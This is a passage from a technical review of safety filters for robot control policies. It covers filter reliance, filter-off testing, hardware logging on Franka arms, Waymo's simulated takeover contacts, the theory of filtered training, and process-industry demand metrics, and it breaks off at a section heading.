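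These results fit with the others if whether a policy comes to need its filter depends on how much reward it loses when corrected. A filter that stops the robot for several seconds reduces the task reward, so training discourages the policy from triggering it. A projection filter that lets the robot move along the limit at full permitted speed barely reduces the reward. In 2D docking, the extra drop was larger for projection than for replacement, as this explanation predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, since the filters also differed in how well they enforced the limits.

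A policy is therefore most likely to rely on the filter when it still triggers the filter regularly after training, the corrections barely reduce its reward, and training penalizes them little or not at all. The pendulum policies that never triggered the filter did equally well without it. The drone at α = 0.1 is the opposite case, because the penalty was weak and the filter kept its return high.

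### Equal return without equal safety

Return measures only what the reward function includes, so it may barely change when a policy violates a constraint. At the far end of the figure eight, a drone exactly on the path is 10 cm outside the permitted region and earns 1 point per step, while a drone that stops at the limit earns 0.98. The equal returns at α = 10 show that the policy can follow the path without the filter, but they are no evidence that it stays inside the limits.

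Success rates have the same weakness. With the explicit replacement filter, the unpenalised docking policies succeeded in 85% of episodes with the filter and 83% without it, which looks like independence. In the unfiltered episodes, they averaged 155 steps in violation of a speed limit. The penalised policies in 2D docking show it as well:

| Filter used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
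|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit replacement | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Implicit replacement | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit projection | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit projection | 95% | 77% | 156 |

For both projection filters, the penalty raised the spacecraft's docking rate without the filter from about 20% to almost 80%, but the policies still broke a speed limit about 150 times per episode, no less often than without the penalty. The docking rate alone would not show this, so a filter-off test should report violations and task performance separately.

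### Reducing reliance

The most common remedy is to penalise interventions, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared correction size. Krasowski and colleagues found a constant penalty sufficient on their tasks, although it treats small and large corrections alike.

The size of the penalty matters in either case. In the docking tasks, each intervention subtracted 0.001 points and a successful docking earned 1 point, so 150 interventions subtracted only 0.15. Policies that trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit. These policies averaged about one violation per 2D episode without a filter and docked in 68 to 93% of episodes. Hamilton and colleagues rate this configuration as the most effective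 overall, but the comparison is uneven because the penalties differ by a factor of at least 100. The small penalty also doesn't fully explain dependence on the filter, since in 3D docking it was enough to reduce unfiltered violations to between one and six per episode for policies trained with three of the four filters. Training without a filter is an option only where violations do no harm, usually in simulation.

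Penalties can also be too large. Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty weights on each of four simulated tasks and found that high weights could severely reduce performance on a pendulum task. On a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly lowered the return of one of the two algorithms.

Another approach adds the distance between the raw and the filtered action directly to the policy's training loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls this an anticipation loss. Markgraf and colleagues point out that such a loss can only push actions to the edge of the permitted set, because it is zero inside the set. A penalty in the reward also reflects later interventions that an action leads to, so it can move the policy further inside. They get the same effect with a second critic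 that predicts future penalties. The difference matters for a robot that will run without its filter, because a policy that operates right at the edge has no margin for error.

An intervention budget, like the one in Wang's heating study, adjusts the penalty to keep corrections under a limit that someone still has to choose. Wagener, Boots and Cheng instead end each training episode at the first intervention. This approach has stronger support, at least when the filter looks far enough ahead.

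*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates updates that improve task performance with blocks of updates that pull the policy's outputs toward the permitted set. This avoids combining the two goals in a weighted sum. The paper applies the method to simulated control and autonomous racing.

Gradually removing the filter during training is an obvious idea, but the work covered here offers little evidence for it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention earlier work with this aim but did not test the approach. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that becomes less restrictive as its model of the robot improves. That filter stays on, so the policy gains freedom but does not have to satisfy the constraints without the filter.

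### Manipulation and VLA policies

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether training a manipulation or VLA policy behind a filter makes the policy rely on the filter. The closest is by Huang and colleagues, who ran versions of π0.5 on a physical arm with and without a filter. Besides the version trained on varied paths, they tested one trained on demonstrations that went around obstacles in several ways. The table shows the share of collision-free episodes on the sponge task.

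| Demonstrations | Familiar obstacles, no filter | Unfamiliar obstacles, no filter | Either, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied paths, no blocking obstacle | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 65% | 35% | 100% |

The original policy always collided without the filter, and more varied data made the policy itself much safer. In the familiar setting, 80% and 65% are 16 and 13 of 20 episodes, too small a sample to say which kind of demonstration is better. The filter was off during training, so these figures show how much the finished policies need it but not whether training with it would create such a need. Testing that would require training policies on the same task with and without the filter, then running each policy with the filter on and off.

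Such tests are becoming more relevant because developers have begun to adapt large pretrained controllers to the filters they will run behind. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), for example, does this for humanoid robots.

Policies that learn from demonstrations can also come to rely on a layer, even without a reward. Suppose an operator teaches an arm with a soft controller to wipe a table, and gets a gentle push by commanding the hand to a point below the surface. If the dataset stores the commanded positions, the policy learns to aim below the table, which will make a stiffer arm press much harder.

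## How can prevented violations be measured on a real robot?

Most of the counts described so far come from simulators, where an evaluator can restore a saved state and let a policy crash without damaging anything. On hardware, an evaluator can't create exact branches, because a half-tipped glass can't be put back at the same angle and speed. Even two episodes with the same layout differ in lighting and by a few millimetres in position. An unfiltered run may damage the robot or hurt someone, and some limits are inside the manufacturer's controller, which may not report what it changed. Evaluators can work around these obstacles in five main ways, each of which relies on an assumption that isn't needed in simulation.

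| Method | What it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logging raw and executed commands on one clock | Interventions, correction sizes, an upper bound on the unfiltered risk | The log covers every layer |
| Replaying logged moments in a simulator | An estimate of what each intervention prevented | The simulator predicts contact and other people's reactions well |
| Shadow mode | Would-be interventions and real violations in the same run | Unfiltered motion is acceptable |
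| Filter-off tests with soft or dummy objects | Violations by the policy without its filter | The policy treats the dummy like the real object |
| Removing one layer at a time | Credit by removal for that layer | The remaining layers keep the test safe |

### Logging commands on a Franka arm

The policy and the robot's controller often run on different computers. If a hand moves at 0.5 metres per second and the two clocks differ by 20 milliseconds, the log contains a 1 cm correction that no layer made. A simple fix is to number each policy action and pass the number along with the command, so that log entries can be matched without time stamps.

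Franka's arms are a useful test case because their software is well documented. Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the manual for the control library, describes two functions that can change a command before it leaves the user's computer, a rate limiter and a low-pass filter. The rate limiter is now off by default, and Franka Robotics' *Class Robot* warns that turning it on "could distort your motion". The low-pass filter smooths commands and has a default cutoff of 100 Hz. A standard first-order filter with this cutoff passes about 39% of a sudden change in the first millisecond and 91% after five. An evaluator who compares the command sent with the one the arm reports back would therefore find an apparent intervention in almost every cycle in which the command changes. The evaluator can avoid this by disabling the filter or applying the same smoothing to the raw command before comparing.

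When a user commands torque, the arm adds torque to compensate for gravity and friction, so the total at the joint differs from the command even when nothing has limited the command. The desired torque in the arm's state report excludes both additions, so it is the value to compare with the command.

An evaluator can work out from the log what the rate limiter did, or would have done. The arm calculates the torque rate from two successive commands:

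rate = (τₖ − τₖ₋₁) / 0.001 s

Suppose the last command was 10 Nm and the next request is 14 Nm. That is a rate of 4000 Nm per second, four times the limit. If the limiter is on and the smoothing is off, the arm receives 11 Nm. If both are off, the arm aborts the motion and reports a torque discontinuity. For this constraint, the one-step check needs neither a simulator nor an unfiltered run.

The arm's error reports are less informative. Franka Robotics' *Struct Errors* lists 41 true-or-false flags, which show which limit was exceeded but not by how much. A program can also clear many errors automatically and continue, so a log should record every stop, not just the final state.

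Some of the flags are defined counterfactually. The self-collision flag is true if the robot "would have collided with itself", and two others are true if a commanded motion would take a joint past its position limit. But according to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, those two have always been false since version 0.15.0, released in January 2025, so an evaluator who still counts them will find zero joint-limit violations for every policy. Their designated replacement is true if the robot actually moved past a joint limit.

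The arm can also record contacts without stopping. Users set two thresholds for the estimated external force. The arm reports a contact when the force is between them, and registers a collision and stops when the force exceeds the upper one. Setting the lower threshold well below the upper one lets the log capture light touches. However, the forces are estimates, and abrupt motion without contact can exceed a low threshold.

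### Waymo's simulated contacts

The most developed example of replaying logged moments comes from self-driving cars, where the protective layer was a human operator who could take over. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports both the contacts that occurred and those Waymo predicted would have occurred if the operators had not taken over.

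For each takeover, Waymo gave the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data to the software version the car had been running, and simulated the next few seconds. At first, all other road users moved as recorded. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded motion with a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again. The second step is necessary because other drivers had reacted to the operator's driving. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator drove on, the car behind doesn't brake in the recording, so it would hit the simulated car.

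Cars with operators were in 19 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27. Waymo counts two of the actual contacts as simulated because the outcome would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Cars without an operator had one actual contact in a further 65,000 miles, bringing the totals to 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Contacts | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
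| Angled, mostly at intersections | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| All | 18 | 29 |
| With at least a 10% chance of minor injury | 4 | 13 |

Most of the actual contacts are rear-end collisions, because an operator can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a light. Nearly all the angled collisions are simulated. Someone who saw only the actual contacts would have concluded that the software almost never got into angled collisions, and would have underestimated how severe its contacts could be.

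Counting takeovers would have been a poor substitute for the simulations. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. Only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. Waymo counted every end of automated driving, while certain California regulations at the time used "disengagement" only for certain safety-relevant cases, so the two totals are not comparable.

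The 29 simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how people react. In one event, a car came toward Waymo's car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, Waymo's car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no contact. Waymo's models also produce a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. Simulating a range of reaction times would give a probability of contact for each event and an interval for the total number of contacts.

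The miles without an operator are a direct test with the filter off, but there are only 65,000 of them. One contact in that distance is about 15 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 86. For the cars with operators, actual and simulated contacts together come to 7.5 per million miles. The two rates are compatible, but the interval is so wide that almost any other estimate would be too.

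Replaying a robot arm's log is harder in some ways than replaying a car's. An arm touches objects on purpose, so its replay can't simply end at the first contact, and the force that follows is often what matters. The evaluator also has to generate the camera images the policy would have seen. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, made a visual copy of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. The copy models the arm's movement but not the physics of contact, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. A replay based on such a copy would tend to make the policy look better than it is.

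A replay should also include the arm's own limits. Franka Robotics specifies that the speed limit of each joint on the Franka Research 3 depends on the joint's position. The first joint can turn at up to 2.62 radians per second in the middle of its range, but at only 0.44 radians per second when it is 0.1 radians from its position limit and moving toward it. A simulator with a fixed speed limit would carry out motions that the real arm would abort.

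### Shadow mode

In shadow mode the raw action still drives the robot, so the risk on hardware is the same as without a filter. But a single run records both the interventions the filter would have made and what happened without them. Finding those outcomes in a simulator would require branching the run.

Suppose an evaluator runs 40 episodes with foam obstacles and the filter in shadow mode. The filter would have intervened in 22 episodes, and 6 of these end in contact, while none of the other 18 do. The policy's contact rate is 6/40 = 15%, with a 95% interval of 7 to 29%, and 16 of the 22 first interventions would have been unnecessary. If the filter had been active, with the same 22 interventions and no contacts, the evaluator could have concluded only that the policy's contact rate was at most 22/40 = 55%.

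If running the robot without a filter is too dangerous, a looser filter can act while the tested filter stays in shadow mode. For example, the tested filter might log every approach within 5 cm of an obstacle, while the looser filter brakes only at 1 cm. The results then apply to the policy combined with the looser filter.

### What three hardware trials measured

Three groups have compared imitation-learned policies on a physical Franka arm with a filter on and off. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) had the arm carry an object past wine glasses and stacked blocks. Its filter executes the policy's plan only if the plan is free of collisions and the robot could still stop safely afterwards. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested PACS, a filter that slows or stops the arm but keeps it on the path the policy chose. The arm sorted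 blocks next to a person, took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into a mouth. Ahmed and Begum tested their filter, TAIL-Safe, on picking up a piece of candy and placing an object in a bowl. TAIL-Safe estimates whether an action will lead to task failure and, if so, adjusts the action until the estimate improves.

| Filter | Real-robot episodes | Without filter | With filter | Interventions |
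|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | Not reported | Broke the safety rules | Completed the task safely | Not reported |
| PACS | 30 per condition | 79% success, 0% safe success | 80% success, all of it safe | Not reported |
| TAIL-Safe | 50 per condition | 20 to 25% success | 100% success | 0.80 to 0.85 per episode |

The definition of "unsafe" differs across the three trials. For PACS, a violation occurs when the space the robot could reach overlaps with the space a person could reach, and the robot has more kinetic energy than the task permits. The limit is zero for sorting and 0.001 joules for the fork. If the fork and arm together act like a mass of 2 kg, 0.001 joules corresponds to a speed of about 3 cm per second.

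Without the filter, the policies broke this rule in 56% of time steps on average, and at least once in every episode. This shows that the policies had not learned to slow down near people, but not how often the robot would have hit someone, because Römer and colleagues do not count contacts. Their filter enforces the same rule that the evaluation scores, so zero violations with the filter on shows that the filter worked as designed, and the 56% is roughly how often it would have intervened.

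PACS also helps with attribution because it slows the arm but keeps it on the policy's own path, so later interventions still happen at positions the policy chose. On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a control barrier function, which pushed the arm into positions far from the training data. The success rate was 43% with the barrier function, compared with 80% for PACS.

Jung and colleagues demonstrate the filter on a physical arm but give no counts, so they don't measure its effect there. In their simulation of a can-moving task, one type of policy succeeded in 78% of episodes, but in only 58% of episodes did it succeed without a violation. The filter raised that share to 68%, but episodes took almost twice as long. In a simulated maze, a policy from late in training triggered the filter less often than an early version, although its training did not reward safety.

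Of the three, only TAIL-Safe reports an intervention count from hardware. Its "unsafe" actions are those likely to make the task fail, for instance because the object leaves the camera's view, so the count provides little evidence about physical harm. The published 25% success rate for the candy task also can't be exact, because 25% of 50 episodes is 12.5.

The count still allows a consistency check. The filtered candy episodes on the real robot averaged 0.80 recoveries, TAIL-Safe's term for interventions. The number of episodes with a recovery cannot exceed the total number of recoveries, so at least 20% of the episodes had none. Those episodes all succeeded. Episodes that would not trigger a recovery should be equally common without the filter, so the unfiltered success rate of 25% is consistent with the count.

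The simulation figures for the same task are inconsistent. The 200 filtered episodes averaged 0.63 recoveries each, so at least 37% of them succeeded without one, but only 20% of the 200 unfiltered episodes succeeded. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two conditions may have differed in something else, such as the starting positions, or the count may leave out some corrections. Anyone can run this check on a published hardware trial that reports success rates and interventions per episode.

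### Dummies and staged removal

Dummy objects allow tests with the filter off on tasks where a mistake would injure someone. Römer and colleagues used a printed face with a cut-out mouth for all their measurements on the feeding task. They also ran the task with a real person, but kept the filter on. A printed face doesn't flinch or turn away, so the results may not hold for people who do.

Foam obstacles soften the impact, so an evaluator can count contacts with them but can't judge whether hitting a hard obstacle would have exceeded a force limit. Slowing the robot also changes the result, because an arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

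Removing layers one at a time is safer, starting with those that have another layer behind them. Franka's rate limiter is a good first candidate. Franka Robotics already recommends switching it off for the first tests of a new controller, because limiting a command that isn't smooth can make the arm unstable. If the arm then aborts a motion, the evaluator learns that the limiter would have changed the command. The abort ends the motion, so the evaluator can find only the first such command in each run.

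When one layer is turned off, the others have to stay the same. In simulation, Römer and colleagues compared three setups: the policy with its usual hand-position controller, the policy with PACS, and the policy with PACS but without its safety stops. Average success over three tasks was 91% with the usual controller, 70% with PACS without the stops, and 69% or 72% with full PACS, depending on the safety rule. The stops had almost no effect on success. Without the setup that left them out, the drop of about 20 points would have seemed to come from the stops rather than from other parts of the stack. Römer and colleagues suspect that small errors in converting hand positions to joint angles caused the drop.

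An unfiltered run also has to keep the same timing as the filtered run. The RAIL filter needs about 0.42 seconds per plan on the real arm, so the policy plans ahead from a predicted state while the arm is still moving. If the unfiltered run drops this delay, the upper bound from the intervention log no longer applies. Leaving the filter in shadow mode preserves the delay.

### What machines in Europe will have to record

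Outside the laboratory, an evaluator may have only the records that the manufacturer chose to keep or that the law requires. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. In their example, the driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

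In the European Union, the main law for such machines is the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, six days later than the date first printed, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Ståhl and Romani report that in May 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

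The regulation sets separate requirements for recording software's safety-related decisions and for what a machine must report while it works. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a function that lets a remote supervisor follow their movements and alerts the supervisor to dangerous situations that require them to step in. A robot that brakes for people a hundred times a day without help may never need to send such an alert, so a file of alerts would miss most prevented violations. This requirement does not cover fixed arms, because they are not mobile machinery.

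A record of every safety stop would be more useful, because it gives the same upper bound as an intervention log. For example, a warehouse robot might work 1,000 shifts without a collision, with its safety system as the only layer that intervenes. If that system stops the robot at least once in 30 of those shifts, the upper bound on the share of shifts with a prevented collision is 3%, or about 4% allowing for sampling error. The record would also give the time to the first stop.

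To measure the size of a correction, the log must include the rejected command as well as the stop. It must also include enough sensor data to replay the moment if we want to find out whether the stop was necessary. If the log contains only one entry per stop, nobody can tell whether another layer would have prevented the same collision.

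## Does the policy's own risk matter if the filter always stays on?

On the system-level view, only the whole robot's violations count, because a robot arm can hit someone only with the motion it executes. Actions that the filter discards never reach the motors, and nobody intends to run the policy without the filter.

There are also practical arguments for this view. A safety filter can be much simpler than a VLA policy, and so easier to check, and one filter can serve many policies. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter lets designers optimise the task policy as if the safety constraints did not exist. They also argue that safety guarantees do not set an impossible standard, because a guarantee rules out only a specified class of failures under stated operating conditions (the operational design domain). If the filter catches every unsafe proposal within those conditions, penalising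 the policy for such proposals could make the robot worse at its job without making anyone safer.

### The theorem on filtered training

The best formal support for this view is the 2025 theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. It assumes a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set:

- The filter's output always keeps the robot in the safe set, whatever the policy proposes.
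- If the proposed action already keeps the robot in the safe set, the filter leaves it unchanged.

With such a filter, the robot stays safe throughout training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges on the filtered task. A policy that is optimal for the filtered task, and runs with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never leaves the safe set. If training ends within ε of the optimum, the filtered robot's reward is within ε of that best safe policy's.

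The last result follows from the two conditions. Under the first, the executed actions always amount to some safe policy, so a filtered robot cannot outperform the best safe policy. Under the second, the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the learner can always find it.

The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the reward, the filter and the robot's dynamics stay the same over time. Worn brakes or a heavier gripper would violate the last assumption.

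The result covers only executed actions. In the earlier shelf example, proposals of 2 cm and 20 cm produced the same move and the same reward, so either can belong to an optimal policy. A policy can therefore be optimal under the theorem even if it proposes a collision at every step.

The experiments used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback (model predictive shielding, introduced earlier). It allowed no violations during training on either task across five random seeds. The second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods that trained without a filter. Policies trained behind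 either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The learned estimate failed the first condition. The simulating filter met it but probably failed the second, because it also rejects safe actions when its fallback cannot safely continue from them. A physical robot would have to run such simulations with imperfect knowledge of its surroundings, and errors of a few millimetres removed much of the benefit of Bolla's filter.

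*FAITH* applies the theorem to its own learned filter and states that the result is no guarantee for the deployed controller. It also handles a case the theorem does not cover, in which the robot can no longer avoid a violation. A hard projection is undefined there because no action is permitted. The *FAITH* filter instead minimises the size of its correction plus a heavily weighted estimate of the worst future harm, so it favours the least harmful action when all are unsafe. In simulation, a walking humanoid avoided a protected region with a safety rate of 99.95% and retained 97% of its unfiltered return. After a strong push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the region.

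### Policies that cooperate with a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to contests between two robots, again assuming perfect filters. Its method, S2C, trains a policy with a learned filter on and keeps the filter on after training. The test was a game in which four-legged robots race to a touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the symmetric version both robots try to score, and in the asymmetric version one attacks and the other defends.

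The paper also tested policies from four other training methods, with and without the same filter. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the filter to the result with it.

| Training method | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, asymmetric | Wins, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% → 87.6% | 56.0% → 51.3% | 69.7% → 69.1% | 68.1% → 46.0% |
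| Penalty for violations | 75.9% → 89.2% | 52.8% → 53.5% | 68.9% → 76.6% | 51.4% → 41.6% |
| Limit on expected cost (CPO) | 65.3% → 84.3% | 37.6% → 40.5% | 46.9% → 71.4% | 22.3% → 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 69.1% → 91.5% | 37.2% → 44.6% | 67.6% → 75.7% | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| S2C, always filtered | 90.0% | 76.5% | 87.9% | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, the added filter made every policy safer and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. The paper's discussion focuses on these results. Late filtering did less well in the asymmetric game, where three of the four methods lost between 10 and 22 points in win rate, and the first became no safer, although its results varied widely between training runs.

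The paper's explanation is that policies trained without the filter keep proposing actions that the filter has to override, while S2C policies learn to "cooperate with the filter". This is plausible, but the paper gives no intervention rates to confirm it. If it is right, even someone who cares only about how the whole robot behaves has a reason to make the policy propose fewer unsafe actions, because each override can lower performance.

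Even with the filter always on, the S2C robots violated a safety constraint in 10 to 12% of simulated games. Against a human opponent, also with the filter on, the physical robot violated a constraint in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender. These opponents were trying to win, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a robot in a quiet warehouse would violate a constraint.

Some developers therefore also train the policy for safety. In *RECREG* (2026), the shield can let unsafe actions through while it is still learning, and the task policy has its own safety-aware training update.

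### Unsafe attempts and missed ones

Let an unsafe attempt be an occasion on which the policy would cause a violation if the filter did nothing. A long push against a post counts once. The whole robot's residual risk is then

violations per episode = unsafe attempts per episode × share of attempts that the filter misses

provided that the filter causes no violations of its own. Suppose a careful policy makes 10 unsafe attempts per 1,000 episodes and a careless one makes 200, and the same filter misses one attempt in 100.

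| | Careful policy | Careless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts per 1,000 episodes | 10 | 200 |
| Expected violations per 1,000 episodes | 0.1 | 2 |
| Chance of no violations in 500 episodes | 95% | 37% |
| Expected unsafe attempts in 500 episodes | 5 | 100 |

The careless policy causes violations 20 times as often as the careful one, but a 500-episode test barely distinguishes them. A test with no violations is only 2.6 times as likely with the careful policy. The difference would be obvious in a fleet of 1,000 robots each completing 100 episodes a day, which would have about 10 violations a day with the careful policy and 200 with the careless one.

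The attempts show the difference between the policies much sooner. In just 50 episodes, the careless policy would make about 10 attempts and the careful policy probably none or one. Counting attempts requires branching from each episode's first intervention, because a raw count of interventions includes unnecessary ones.

Someone who takes the system-level view can propose testing the whole robot for longer, which works if enough episodes are available. The careless policy would have a 95% chance of at least one violation in about 1,500 episodes. Showing that the rate is as low as the careful policy's takes far more. The evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per 1,000. That is feasible in many simulators but expensive on hardware, and the result applies only to that combination of policy and filter.

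Testing also provides less evidence about the filter when the policy is careful, because the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions. If the filter catches all 5 unsafe actions proposed by a careful policy, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still 45%, compared with 3% if it catches all 100 proposed by a careless policy. A robot with a careful policy can therefore have a good safety record even though its filter is poorly tested. To measure the miss rate, an evaluator should test the filter in simulation with deliberately unsafe actions as well as the policy's own.

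### Why a policy may find the blind spots

A single miss rate is an average over situations. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 attempts involving ordinary objects but one in five involving clear glass. Per 1,000 episodes, the careless policy makes 190 attempts involving ordinary objects and 10 involving clear glass. The expected number of violations is 190 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.19.

Now suppose the policy continues training behind this filter, with a reward only for speed. The quickest route passes through obstacles. The filter blocks that route around ordinary objects, so the policy rarely gains by trying it. Around glass the route often works, and the policy receives the full reward. After training, the policy might make 50 attempts to pass through ordinary objects and 50 to pass through glass. The total has fallen from 200 to 100, which would look like an improvement to someone who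 counted only interventions, but the expected number of violations has risen to 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.2 = 10.05.

The theorem rules this out by assuming that the filter has no blind spots. If the filter does have them, a policy whose reward leaves out safety has no reason to avoid them. Penalizing interventions doesn't help, because the filter doesn't intervene when it misses an unsafe action. Penalizing actual violations or ending the episode when one occurs does help, because both reduce the reward the policy gets from violations the filter misses.

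None of these papers measures how often policies learn to exploit a filter in this way. The closest evidence comes from Wang's heating study, in which a network apparently exploited errors in its energy model.

### Layers that fail together

A second filter helps less if both filters can fail for the same reason. If each filter misses one attempt in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt only once in 10,000. But two filters that use the same camera will both fail to detect the same glass vase. Filters that share a model of the robot will make the same error in estimating its braking distance, and filters that run on one computer will both stop if it crashes.

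Reliability engineers often describe such shared failures with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of a component's failures have a common cause that also disables its partner. Applied to two filters with miss rate m, the model gives approximately

chance that both miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

| β | Chance that both miss | Violations per 1,000 episodes, careless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.02 |
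| 5% | 0.059% | 0.12 |
| 15% | 0.157% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1% | 2 |

With β at 5%, the risk is about six times what simple multiplication gives. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six petroleum installations. Their values ranged from 11 to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5 to 7% in the industry's data handbook. They conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. β also varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. These figures are for valves and detectors, so they can't be transferred to robot filters, but a fault in one camera could cause two programs that read it to fail together.

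The same problem can arise with a single filter if it shares a sensor with the policy. A policy that can't see the vase is more likely to move toward it, and the filter is then more likely to allow the move. Unsafe attempts are therefore concentrated where the filter is weakest. A miss rate measured with random unsafe actions would underestimate how often the filter misses this robot's unsafe actions.

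### How process plants count demands

The chemical and petroleum industries have separated control from safety in a similar way for decades. An ordinary control system runs the plant, and a separate safety function, such as an automatic pressure release, acts if something goes wrong. Engineers use the term "demand" for each occasion when the safety function needs to act. The control system corresponds to the policy, and the safety function corresponds to the filter.

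Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 61508 and its process-industry version IEC 61511, classify safety functions by how often they must act. A function that must act at most once a year is in low-demand mode, and one that must act more often is in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. If our two robots each completed 10,000 episodes a year, the careful policy would make 100 unsafe attempts and the careless one 2,000, so both filters would be well above the high-demand threshold.

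For low demand, the standard calculation is the same product as above. King gives an example in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* of a safety function that breaks 0.04 times a year and is tested once a year. A break goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the function fails on demand is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the hazardous event occurs 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year.

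The product stops working when demands are frequent. With 100 demands a year it gives two hazardous events a year, although the function breaks only once in 25 years. King uses a formula that avoids this error, where T is the time between tests in years:

hazard rate = failure rate × (1 − e^(−demand rate × T / 2))

| Demands per year | Simple product (events per year) | King's formula (events per year) |
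|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |

When demands are frequent, the hazard rate is almost equal to the safety function's failure rate. King concludes that engineers can then ignore how often demands occur. This supports the system-level view for one kind of failure. If the filter's computer crashes and nobody notices, either policy will soon cause a violation, though the careful one will take longer to do so.

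But a filter that misjudges a glass vase isn't broken, and it may work on the next attempt and fail on the one after. Each attempt has its own chance of getting through, so violations increase with the number of attempts and King's cap does not apply. For learned or camera-based filters, such misses may well be more common than crashes. An evaluator should estimate the two separately, using the failure rate for lasting faults and the product for misses that depend on the situation.

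According to *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), IEC 61511 permits either the probability of failure on demand or the failure rate per hour as the measure for high-demand functions, but gives no guidance on which to use. In the paper's gas flare example, an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year tightens the permitted probability of failure on demand from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which moves the function up one safety integrity level on a scale of four. The permitted failure rate per hour, however, does not change.

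Engineers also cannot assume that the ordinary control system almost never fails. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes a clause in IEC 61511 that applies when an analysis treats such a system as a possible cause of accidents. The analysis may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous operation. Designers who want to claim a lower rate have to treat the controller as a safety system. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that where a control system's failures can increase how often a safety system has to act, the design should account for those failures and keep the two systems independent and separate.

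Plants also record demands on their safety systems during operation. *Process Safety Metrics*, a 2022 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), sorts indicators into four tiers, with the most serious incidents in Tier 1. Demands on safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, belong in Tier 3 as near misses, even if the system worked. For a robot, the equivalent is to count a filter intervention that prevented a collision as a near miss as well as a success.

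The American Petroleum Institute (API) requires companies that follow its recommended practice to develop and use Tier 3 indicators. But API (2024) and CCPS both consider these indicators too specific to each facility to compare across the industry, and API's annual survey collects only Tiers 1 and 2. Intervention rates are likewise too specific to each filter to compare across filters. CCPS adds that near-miss reports often increase at first because a company has become better at noticing near misses. A robot's intervention rate can also rise after an upgrade to the filter's sensors, even if the policy hasn't changed.

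### A filter that made drones less safe

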